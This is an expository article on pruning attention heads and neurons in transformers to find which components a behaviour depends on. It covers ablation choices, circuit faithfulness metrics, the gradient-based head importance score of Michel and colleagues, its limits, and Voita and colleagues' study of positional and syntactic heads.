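# Pruning attention heads and neurons to find the important parts of a transformer

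## What it means to remove a head or a neuron

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained neural network. Engineers prune to get a smaller or faster model that still works. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, prune to find which parts a behaviour depends on. Both groups remove a part, run the model again, and measure the change. Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models.

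### The parts of a transformer layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation between the first vectors and the last as a running sum, the residual stream. At each position, the stream starts as the token's vector, and every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. Layers never overwrite the stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

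Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For position i, a head computes weights Aᵢⱼ over the positions j that it can draw on, and adds this vector to the stream:

h(x)ᵢ = Wₒ · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wᵥ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, the matrix Wᵥ selects what to copy from there, and the matrix Wₒ determines how the result enters the stream at position i. A head therefore moves information from one token position to another. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, works on each position separately and contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, called its activation, which scales the neuron's output vector. This vector is fixed after training. The block adds up the scaled vectors and writes the total to the stream.

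Textbooks usually describe attention as concatenating the outputs of all heads and multiplying the result by one large matrix, which makes it hard to see that the heads' contributions are added together. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and summing the results gives exactly the same output.

A sum is easy to edit term by term. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a variable in front of each head:

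attention output = Σₕ ξₕ · Attₕ(x)

The variable ξₕ is a gate. Setting it to 1 leaves the head's contribution unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes that contribution without changing the weights in the rest of the model. A neuron or a whole MLP block can be gated in the same way. Gates can also take other values, so the sensitivity of the model's loss to a gate can serve as an importance score for its head, and gradient descent can learn which gates to set to 0.

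Closing a head's gate saves no computation, because the model still computes the head's output and then multiplies it by zero. To make the model faster, one has to remove the head's matrices. When Michel and colleagues did this for half the heads of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in masked words, the model processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64. With batches of one or four examples, the gain was under 3%.

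Removing heads, neurons or MLP blocks is called structured pruning. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the matrices. It can remove more weights for the same loss of accuracy, but the matrices stay the same size. It is also less useful for understanding the model, because a head has an input and an output that one can inspect, while a few thousand weights scattered across forty matrices usually don't.

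Even structured pruning can remove units of very different sizes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five language models, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. It is practical to delete every head in turn, but usually not every neuron, so work on neurons relies heavily on approximate scores.

### What to put in place of the missing output

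Ablation means replacing a component's output to see what depends on it. Setting a gate to 0 is the special case in which the replacement is a vector of zeros. Researchers also commonly replace the output with its mean over some dataset, or with a corrupted activation, which is the component's output on a changed prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes computing the mean from 20,000 samples, with a separate mean for each token position.

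Setting a component's output to zero can harm the model even if that output carries no information about the prompt, because the rest of the model never trained without it. For example, if a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, every later layer has adjusted to an input that includes that vector. Zeroing the head gives those layers an input unlike any they saw in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses this to explain how zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can disturb relevant ones in later layers, and reports that with zeros, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zero is typically outside a component's normal range unless the network trained with something like layer dropout, which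 switches off layers at random during training, so the network has already trained with missing outputs.

Replacing a component's output with its mean avoids the worst of this, because it keeps whatever is constant in the output and deletes only what varies with the prompt. But the mean can be a value the component never produces. For example, if a head writes a vector v on half the prompts and −v on the other half, its mean is zero. A corrupted activation is always a real output of the component, but it may never occur naturally alongside the untouched outputs of the other components.

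Corrupted activations also let the experimenter choose what to test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while using those from the Italian version of the sentence locates components that track the language. A component that responds identically to both prompts looks irrelevant, so a null result shows only that the component is irrelevant to the difference between them.

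Zero is not always the worst choice. In convolutional image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing significantly less damaging than substituting the mean. A plausible reason is that many units in such networks output exactly zero on many images, which would make zero an ordinary value for them. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) generally prefer corrupted activations, but on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their method did poorly with corrupted activations and recovered the right answer perfectly with zeros. Some findings hold under either replacement. Li and Subramani used zeros for their main experiments, repeated them with means, and drew the same conclusions.

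### Nodes, edges and circuits

Every component adds its output to one shared stream, so that output can reach every component in the layers above it, not just those in the next layer. Conmy and colleagues therefore treat the model as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge connects one component's output to another's input. Their graph of GPT-2 Small, a language model with only 12 layers, has about 32,000 edges.

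Ablating a node changes the input to every later component that receives its output, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one of them and the rest still receive the original output. Edge ablation can therefore distinguish cases that node ablation can't, such as a head that affects the answer directly and a head that affects it only through one particular neuron.

A circuit is a subgraph that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test this claim by measuring faithfulness. They run the model on a normal prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and compare the output with the full model's. Conmy and colleagues compare the outputs using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the circuit and the full model give identical predictions. Another common measure takes the difference between the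 logits of the right and wrong answers, and reports the circuit's difference as a percentage of the full model's. Circuit size has to be judged separately, because a circuit that included the whole model would be perfectly faithful.

Faithfulness scores depend on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes or edges (or longer paths), at which token positions, and with what replacement values. When Miller and colleagues varied such details on known circuits, the scores changed a great deal. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. With means or corrupted activations, for example, the circuit doesn't have to handle general grammar, because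 the replaced components still supply whatever is common to all the prompts. With zeros, it has to handle the grammar too. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation.

### Necessary, sufficient, and what it does

People use pruning results to answer at least three questions: whether a component is necessary (the behaviour fails without it), whether the retained set is sufficient (the behaviour survives when everything else is removed), and what the component does. A small invented model shows how much the answers can differ.

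Suppose the model has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". Heads A and B each write the number 2 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. Head C writes 3 on every prompt. Neuron N adds up what the three heads wrote. If the total is at least 5, N pushes the output to "are"; otherwise the model outputs "is". On a plural prompt, ablations then give these results:

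| Change | Total at N | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | are |
| A set to zero | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | are |
| B set to zero | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | are |
| A and B set to zero | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | is |
| C set to zero | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | is |
| C set to its mean | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | are |

Zeroing one component at a time identifies C and N as the important parts (without N, the output is always "is"). A and B appear dispensable, although they are the only heads that carry information about the subject. Keeping only C and N fails because the total is then 3. Keeping A, C and N works because the total is 5, even though the full model works without A. C appears necessary only because its output was set to zero, and replacing that output with its mean changes nothing.

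Suppose a researcher settles on A, C and N and checks that this reduced model breaks when any one of the three is removed. Deleting A gives the same result as deleting C, even though one signals a plural and the other is a constant offset. Deletion also doesn't reveal what A responds to. A might detect plural subjects or nouns ending in "s", and both explanations predict the same results on prompts about keys and cups. A prompt such as "The children in the garden" would distinguish them, but that is a new input, and someone would have to think of the second explanation before knowing to try it.

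Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish necessity from sufficiency with two kinds of replacement. Putting a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Putting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In the invented model, A is sufficient but not necessary. Inserting its plural output into a run on the singular prompt gives a total of 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, which produces "are". They call this an OR gate, since either head is enough. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both components, so each is necessary but neither restores anything alone.

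They warn that restoring the output of N, a late component, would also bring back "are", but only because that output already includes the effects of the upstream heads.

Necessity alone can also be weak evidence, because deleting enough of any model will hurt it. Li and Subramani correct for this by comparing the circuit with a random set of other components, matched in number and type. Their measure is the accuracy left after deleting the random set, minus the accuracy left after deleting the circuit, as a fraction of the full model's accuracy. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were clearly necessary on five of six tasks. They then deleted the circuits of other tasks. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting other tasks' circuits did on average; with the other method, the gap was 5.4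 points. Much of what those circuits contain seems to resemble C in the invented model. The task fails without it, but so do other tasks, so identifying it reveals little about how the model solves this one.

### Pruning before transformers

The idea of pruning networks to explain them, as well as to shrink them, predates the transformer by almost thirty years. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* proposed removing whole units from small networks, partly to improve learning and partly to describe a network's behaviour in terms of a few rules. It defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so Mozer and Smolensky gave each unit a gate and used the derivative of the error with respect to the gate, taken with the gate fully open. A backward pass computes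 this derivative for all units at once. It is only an approximation, because it describes the effect of closing the gate slightly, while deleting the unit closes it completely.

One of Mozer and Smolensky's examples is a network with four on/off inputs that should switch on when the first two inputs are on, with one exception: it should also switch on when all four are off. After training with two hidden units, one unit handles the rule and the other the exception, and their average relevance scores were 1.49 and 0.17. Deleting the exception unit leaves a network that follows only the rule, which gives the right answer on 15 of 16 inputs. Mozer and Smolensky counted this simpler description as a gain in understanding, and for some purposes it is, but it describes the pruned network and not the one they had trained. The scores also depended on the error measure. When they computed relevance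 from the usual squared error, the order flipped (0.029 for the rule, 0.033 for the exception), because the derivative of a squared error nearly vanishes on cases the network already gets right.

A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used unstructured pruning in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleting single weights. At the end of training the first derivative of the error is close to zero, so they used the second. A weight's saliency, the predicted increase in error from deleting it, is hu²/2, where u is the weight and h is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. The method assumes that deleting many weights increases the error by the sum of their saliencies. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the predicted error matched the real error for roughly the first 800 deletions, after which the real error was higher. Their main aim was a better small network, but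 they also charted the saliencies of a larger one by hand, found that whole groups of parameters were expendable, and removed its second-to-last layer.

In 1992 Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, challenged the assumption that the damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. In every problem they tried, the weights interacted strongly, much like A and B in the invented model, where deleting either is harmless but deleting both breaks the model. In a nine-weight network for exclusive-or (on when exactly one of two inputs is on), Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Their own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for the interactions and readjusts all the surviving weights after each deletion. It cut one network trained on a logical puzzle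 from 58 weights to 14, few enough that the rules behind the data could be recovered from the remaining weights. Hassibi and Stork suggested that this might help answer the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible.

Adjusting the remaining weights after pruning makes sense for compression, but it is a drawback for anyone studying how the original network worked, because the pruned network computes its answers with different weights. When Michel and colleagues pruned attention heads in 2019, they returned to a method close to Mozer and Smolensky's. They put a gate on each whole head, used a first derivative to rank the gates, and left the remaining weights unchanged.

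## Translation and BERT models with heads removed by a gradient score

Michel and colleagues first removed one head at a time and measured how much performance dropped. They used a gradient score only to remove many heads together. One of their two models translates English into French. Its encoder reads the English sentence, and its decoder writes the French translation one token at a time. The model has three kinds of attention, each with six layers of 16 heads, for 288 heads in total. Encoder self-attention moves information between English positions, decoder self-attention moves it between the French positions written so far, and encoder-decoder attention moves it from English positions to French ones.

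The other model is BERT, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Michel and colleagues trained it further on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They report accuracy for BERT and BLEU for the translation model. BLEU measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the full translation model scores 36.05.

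### Removing one head

Michel and colleagues list the change in BLEU after removing each of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads individually. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01), and four of those raised the score. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain was 0.24. With 96 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so most of the eight effects are probably real, though perhaps not all. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed individually without much change in accuracy.

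The small effects are more convincing because zeroing a head tends to exaggerate its importance. However, the heads are dispensable only one at a time. Michel and colleagues call a head redundant "given the rest of the model", and the rest of the model was always complete in this experiment.

A small effect on one test set might also be peculiar to that set. Michel and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations on Reddit comments for the translation model and, for BERT, on a second MultiNLI set designed to differ from the first. In both cases, the effects of removing each head on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5. The heads with the largest effects on one dataset also tended to have the largest effects on the other, and Michel and colleagues suggest that these heads are "universally" important. However, both datasets in each pair pose the same task, so the results don't show that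 the same heads matter across tasks. Correlations above 0.5 can also leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, although some of that must be noise because many of the effects are close to zero.

### Keeping one head per layer

In a more drastic test, Michel and colleagues removed all but one head from one attention layer at a time, leaving the other layers complete. They tried each head as the remaining one and reported the best result. In nine of the translation model's 18 attention layers, BLEU with the best single head was slightly higher than with all 16. For most of the other layers, BLEU fell by a few tenths of a point. It fell by 1.31 for the first encoder self-attention layer and by 1.55 for the fifth encoder-decoder layer.

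Removing heads from the last encoder-decoder attention layer lowered the translation model's score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third. A plausible reason is that the decoder gets information about the English sentence only through encoder-decoder attention. Later layers can retrieve information that an earlier layer misses, but no layer comes after the last one to do this. In BERT, removing heads from any one layer lowered the score by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

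A conference reviewer of Michel and colleagues' paper objected that this was an "oracle" result, because they had picked the best head by looking at the test set. Picking the highest of 16 noisy scores inflates the result, even if all 16 heads are equally good. In practice, someone pruning a model has to choose the head before seeing the test data.

In response, Michel and colleagues reran the experiment with separate data for choosing the head. For translation, they chose it on the 2013 news test set and measured BLEU on the 2014 set. For BERT, they chose it on 5,000 training examples and measured accuracy on the validation set. These are some of the results for the translation model:

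| Attention layer | BLEU change, head chosen in hindsight | BLEU change, head chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention, first | −1.31 | −1.96 |
| Encoder-decoder, fifth | −1.55 | −2.75 |
| Encoder-decoder, last | −13.56 | −18.89 |
| Worst of the other 15 layers | −0.36 | −0.67 |

The comparison is rough, because the test set changed along with the selection method. Still, choosing heads with hindsight had clearly improved the earlier results. Reducing a layer to a single head now raised BLEU for only three layers, instead of nine, and at least eight of the losses were statistically significant. But 15 of the 18 layers still lost less than 0.7 BLEU, and the BERT results barely changed. The reviewer found the rerun reassuring and adjusted the paper's score.

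The rerun couldn't address the same reviewer's second complaint, that the experiment reduces one layer at a time. Each test left the other 17 layers with all their heads, so the results don't imply that a translation model with 18 heads would work. Finding out how many heads can be removed at once requires removing them from the whole model, and therefore deciding which to remove first.

### Deriving the score

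288 heads have 2²⁸⁸ subsets, too many to try. Measuring each head's effect individually is possible but slow, so Michel and colleagues, like Mozer and Smolensky before them, used a derivative with respect to the gate.

In a 2020 blog post on the work of Michel and colleagues, Michel starts from the quantity one would ideally like to know. For each sentence x, take the loss with the head's gate open and the loss with it closed, and average the absolute difference:

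average over x of |L(ξₕ = 0) − L(ξₕ = 1)|

The loss L is a number that is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by using its derivatives there. Treat the loss on one sentence as a function of this one gate, with all other gates open, and expand it around ξₕ = 1. Closing the gate is a step of −1, so

L(0) = L(1) − L′(1) + ½L″(c)

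where c is some value between 0 and 1. Dropping the last term leaves L(0) − L(1) ≈ −L′(1). The size of the change is then roughly the size of the derivative, and averaging over the data gives the head importance score:

Iₕ = average over x of |∂L/∂ξₕ|, with all gates at 1

There is an easy way to compute this derivative. Changing the gate by a small amount δ changes the gated output by δ times the head's output vector, Attₕ(x). The effect on the loss is the dot product of that change with the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The chain rule therefore gives

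Iₕ = average over x of |Attₕ(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)|

A head scores high if it writes a large vector in a direction that the loss is sensitive to. A large vector at right angles to the gradient scores zero. For a sentence with several tokens, the score is the absolute value of the sum of the dot products over the token positions. Scoring all 288 heads this way takes about as much computation as training on the same data.

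The gradient score saves more computation on larger models. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They judged it infeasible to measure the effect of each head separately, so they used the gradient score instead. The model has only 64 MLP blocks, so they deleted each one separately and measured the accuracy.

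### Why the score uses absolute values

Suppose a head writes the vector (1, 2) on one sentence, where the gradient is (0.3, −0.1). The dot product is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The positive sign means that opening the gate further would raise the loss, so removing the head should lower the loss by about 0.1. On another sentence the head writes (2, 1) and the gradient is (−0.1, 0.1), so the dot product is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. Here the head helps, and removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1.

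The signed mean of the two contributions is 0, so this head would be among the first removed. The mean of their absolute values is 0.1. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason. A program also has to take the absolute value of each contribution before averaging. If it first sums the loss over a batch of sentences and then differentiates with respect to the gate, contributions with opposite signs cancel.

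The absolute value has a price, which shows up when the head from this example (P) is set beside two others:

| Head | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Signed mean | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| R | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

All three get the same score, even though Q always helps and R always harms. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) applies the score to models that take both images and text, and keeps the signed derivative alongside the absolute one to tell supportive heads from harmful ones.

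When a model is evaluated on its training data, most heads should look like P. Multiplying a head's output by a gate has the same effect as multiplying its output matrix Wₒ by that gate. Training has already adjusted Wₒ until small changes no longer lower the average loss, so the signed mean is close to zero whether or not the head is useful. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) gives the general version of this link, in which a gate's importance equals the joint contribution of the weights just before it.

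This is why Optimal Brain Damage ignored the first derivative and used the second. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, pointed out that the first derivative still varies from one example to the next, even if its mean is zero. If the contributions follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. So in a fully trained model the score mostly measures how much the head's first-order effect varies across sentences, which is quite different from what "importance" usually means.

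Michel and colleagues' score is equivalent to the one that Molchanov and colleagues had proposed for feature maps, the units of convolutional image networks. Michel and colleagues also followed their recommendation to rescale the scores within each layer, dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. Molchanov and colleagues had compared their score with the measured effect of deleting each feature map in a VGG-16 image network trained to recognise bird species. Across all layers, rescaling raised the rank correlation between the score and the measured effect from 0.14 to 0.73.

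However, rescaling discards how large one layer's scores are compared with another's. If all 16 heads in a layer have the same raw score, each gets 1/√16 = 0.25, whether the raw scores were large or small. Rescaled scores are therefore good for comparing heads within a layer, but they can't show that the last encoder-decoder layer matters more than the others.

### Removing heads in order of their score

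Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads across the whole model, 10% at a time, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% (about 58 heads in each case) before performance noticeably suffered. After that, performance fell sharply, and neither model could be reduced to one head per layer. BERT models trained on other tasks could sometimes lose more: about 50% of heads for judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

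These numbers are much less striking than the single-head results, where almost any encoder head could be removed on its own. The heads that can be removed individually can't all be removed together, as with A and B in the invented model.

The damage also depended on the type of attention pruned. When Michel and colleagues pruned one type at a time, the translation model still scored around 30 BLEU after losing 80% of the encoder's self-attention heads or 80% of the decoder's, but removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads was catastrophic. This agrees with the one-head-per-layer test and suggests that translation needs several heads mainly where the decoder attends to the source sentence.

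Performance can collapse because the score ranked a necessary head too low, so a model may need fewer heads than the collapse point suggests. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) compared the score with a method that learns by gradient descent which heads to keep. Both methods pruned the same trained models without changing their weights. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, the model pruned by score got less than 50% of MultiNLI pairs right (guessing would get about a third), while the model with the learned selection stayed above 70%. On a small German-to-English translation model with 72 heads, keeping 24 by score gave a BLEU of about 0, and keeping 24 by learned selection gave more than 20.

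Both models therefore had a usable set of 24 heads that ranking by the score did not find. The 20% and 40% that Michel and colleagues found are best read as lower bounds on the share of heads that can be removed. Part of the sharp fall is due to the ranking rather than the model.

Bansal and colleagues could remove a much larger share of the heads in OPT-66B. Average accuracy over 14 tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning, changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP blocks together lowered average accuracy by 5 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples. They also found that the heads that mattered for different tasks overlapped substantially, whereas Michel and colleagues had compared heads within the same task.

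The tasks and the kind of model differ as well as the size, so this comparison doesn't show that larger models have more spare heads. The average also hides differences between tasks. On two of the 14 tasks, accuracy without worked examples rose after 70% of the heads were removed, and on another the full model already did poorly, so it had little accuracy to lose.

### Why the score beat direct measurement

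Michel and colleagues also pruned both models in the order given by the single-head experiments, starting with the heads whose removal had hurt BLEU or accuracy least. This worked worse than pruning by the gradient score. A reviewer of the paper reasonably asked why, since the score is supposed to be a quick approximation to the effect of removing a head.

This is partly because the two rankings had different targets. The score approximates the average absolute change in the loss, while the measured ranking used the signed change in BLEU or accuracy over a whole dataset. A head like P, which helps on some sentences and harms on others, can have no net effect on BLEU and still get a high score. The result therefore doesn't show that a derivative is better than an exact measurement of the same quantity. To test that, Michel and colleagues would have had to close each gate, record the absolute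 change in loss on every sentence, and rank the heads by the average.

An experiment by Molchanov and colleagues suggests that the sign matters too. They measured the exact change in loss from deleting each feature map of VGG-16, then pruned the network in two orders. One began with the deletions that lowered the loss most, and the other with those that changed it least in either direction. To their surprise, the second order kept accuracy higher. They argue that a deletion with a large effect disturbs the network even when it lowers the loss on its own, and that these disturbances accumulate. Michel and colleagues' measured ranking would have had the same weakness, because it removed the heads with the largest gains in BLEU first.

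Noise probably contributed too. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads had a measurable effect on BLEU, so the order of the other 88 must have been close to random. Accuracy is similarly coarse because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, while the loss changes with any shift in the model's confidence.

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) later returned to direct measurement in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. They turned off each head of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in turn and recorded the increase in loss on a few hundred reasoning problems. They argue that a small gradient doesn't guarantee that a head is redundant. To limit the influence of a few problems with huge losses, they split the problems into three or five groups and took the median result.

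Sheth and colleagues then used the head scores to decide which individual weights to delete, and compared this method with Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. With 20% of Llama's weights deleted, accuracy on a set of science questions was 70.8% with their method and 43.9% with Wanda. On school mathematics problems, Wanda did better, with 72.1% against 65.4%. Since Wanda doesn't use gradients, these results don't show whether measuring heads one by one works better than the gradient score of Michel and colleagues.

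### How the ranking develops during training

To see when heads start to differ in importance, Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German-to-English model, with eight heads per layer, and repeated the pruning experiment as training progressed. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), BLEU fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From about the tenth epoch, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the unpruned model's BLEU at that point. In the blog post about this work, Michel dates the first signs of a split between useful and redundant heads to the third epoch.

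Michel and colleagues interpret the early, proportional decline as a sign that all heads are about equally important at first. But the differences may already exist without the score detecting them. The model is changing fast in those epochs, and a derivative taken at one moment may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a head completely. Pruning the early models in several random orders would help distinguish these explanations, since the same decline in every order would support the first.

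*Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) computes the score directly at every epoch, in transformers trained on tables of data. Comparing raw scores across epochs needs care because the gradient of the loss usually shrinks as a model learns, so a head's score can fall without the head becoming less important relative to the others.

### What the score assumes

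The score estimates the effect of removing a head from the effect of a small change in its gate, and this estimate can be badly wrong when the model is confident. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit of the right answer exceeds that of the wrong one by 12ξ − 2, where ξ is the gate of some head. With the head in place (ξ = 1), this margin is 10 and the loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is about 0.00005. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is about −0.0005, so the predicted increase in loss from removing the head is only about 0.0005. Removing it (ξ = 0) actually lowers the margin to −2, so the model gives the wrong answer and the loss rises to 2.13, an increase nearly 4,000 times as large as predicted.

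Mozer and Smolensky ran into the same problem with squared error. As a result, sentences on which the model is unsure dominate the score, which may barely reflect how much a head helps with the easy ones.

The first-order score misses the information in the curvature term, ½L″(c), which the derivation dropped. Molchanov and colleagues left this term out mainly because it takes a lot of computation. Omitting it can make the score less accurate. On an image network trained on ImageNet, their rescaled score had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with the measured effects, compared with 0.72 for the second-derivative score from Optimal Brain Damage. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proposes a score for removing heads that includes both the gradient and curvature terms. When the gradient is zero and the curvature is the same in every direction, this score is proportional to the average squared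 size of a head's output, while the first-order score is zero for every head.

The score is also computed with all gates open, so it treats the other heads as still in place. That is true for the first removal but less accurate for each later one. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes its scores as pruning proceeds, on the grounds that removing any head shifts the gradients and makes old scores out of date. According to Li and colleagues, the method of Michel and colleagues also recomputes scores after every batch of removals, whereas Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads of OPT-66B once for each task and removed them in that order. Recomputing helps if removing one head raises another's score, but not if both score low at the start and are removed in the same batch. Later work on GPT-2 and Llama 3 found many heads that can compensate for one another.

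Finally, each head's score is an average over the dataset. Suppose one head has a sensitivity of 2 on questions, which make up one sentence in a hundred, and 0 on everything else. Its score is 0.02, so a head with a sensitivity of 0.05 on every sentence ranks above it, even though removing the first head might ruin the model's handling of questions. Computing the score on questions alone would reverse the order. Because the score depends on the dataset, researchers could later try using it to find circuits for particular tasks in GPT-2 Small.

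Averaging also hides differences within a sentence, because contributions from different token positions can cancel before the absolute value is taken. Only the head's output enters the formula, so the score doesn't depend on how the head produced it. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that a head focusing sharply on a few tokens and a head spreading its attention over many can get similar scores if their outputs are comparable. It adds a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention, so the ranking can distinguish them.

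## Translation models whose heads were pruned by learned gates

The gradient score of Michel and colleagues ranks heads but doesn't show what they do. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tried to connect a head's importance with its function. They ranked the heads of several translation models, described what the top-ranked heads attend to, and then pruned the models to see whether those heads would be removed last.

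The models translate English into Russian, German or French, and each was trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a standard collection of translation data. Another English-Russian model was trained on 6 million subtitle pairs from OpenSubtitles. All have six encoder layers and six decoder layers with eight heads per attention layer, which gives 48 heads for each of the three kinds of attention. Most of the analysis concerns the 48 encoder heads.

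### Ranking heads by relevance

Voita and colleagues ranked the heads using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed to find which pixels an image classifier relies on. The method starts with the logit of the word the model is about to choose and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then among the neurons below those, and so on.

Each neuron passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose a neuron with relevance 4 adds two inputs that contribute 6 and 2. The first input supplied three quarters of the total, so it receives 3, and the other receives 1. If the contributions are 6 and −2, they sum to 4 and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, so the inputs receive 6 and −2. In both cases, the relevance passed down adds up to 4. When a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them.

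Voita and colleagues stopped the calculation at the encoder layer they wanted to study and added up the relevance of the numbers in each head's output. They normalised these totals across the heads in the layer, then averaged them over every word generated for a set of development sentences. In each layer, a few heads had much higher relevance than the rest.

This ranking divides up the logit of the model's chosen word, whether or not that word is right, rather than measuring the effect of removing a head. It also ignores non-linear activation functions. Where the network multiplies two numbers, such as an attention weight and a value, the method splits the relevance in proportion to their sizes. This split is a convention, since setting either number to zero would make the product zero. Because the scores are normalised, they can't be used to compare the importance of different layers, and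 the same is true of the rescaled scores of Michel and colleagues.

Voita and colleagues compared relevance with a much simpler measure, which they call confidence. A head's confidence is the largest attention weight it gives to any token, excluding the end-of-sentence marker, averaged over many tokens. The two measures mostly agreed. The clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

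### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

Voita and colleagues examined the attention patterns of heads, especially highly ranked ones, and identified three roles. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the previous or next token. Each positional head's largest weight averaged above 0.8, and these heads were often the top-ranked ones in their layers.

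For syntactic heads, they ran a parser over held-out sentences to find four relations: a verb and its subject, a verb and its object, a noun and its adjective, and a verb and its adverb. A head's accuracy on a relation is the share of cases in which its largest weight, again leaving out the end-of-sentence marker, falls on the related word. Many related words stand at a typical distance from each other, so a head that always attends to the next token would already find many adjectives' nouns. Voita and colleagues therefore required an accuracy at least 10% higher than that of a baseline that always picks the most common relative position. These are the results for the best head on each relation in the English-Russian models, with the baseline after the slash:

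| From → to | WMT (%) | OpenSubtitles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The evidence is strong for objects, where the best head beats the baseline by 15 to 38 percentage points, but weak for adjectives, where three of the four results are within two points of the baseline. Even for subjects, the best WMT head is right less than half the time when it starts from the verb. The subtitle model does much better here. Voita and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this is because subtitles contain more varied subjects. About 91% of the subjects in WMT are in the third person, compared with 47% in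 the subtitles, so the subtitle model more often has to work out which form of the Russian verb to use.

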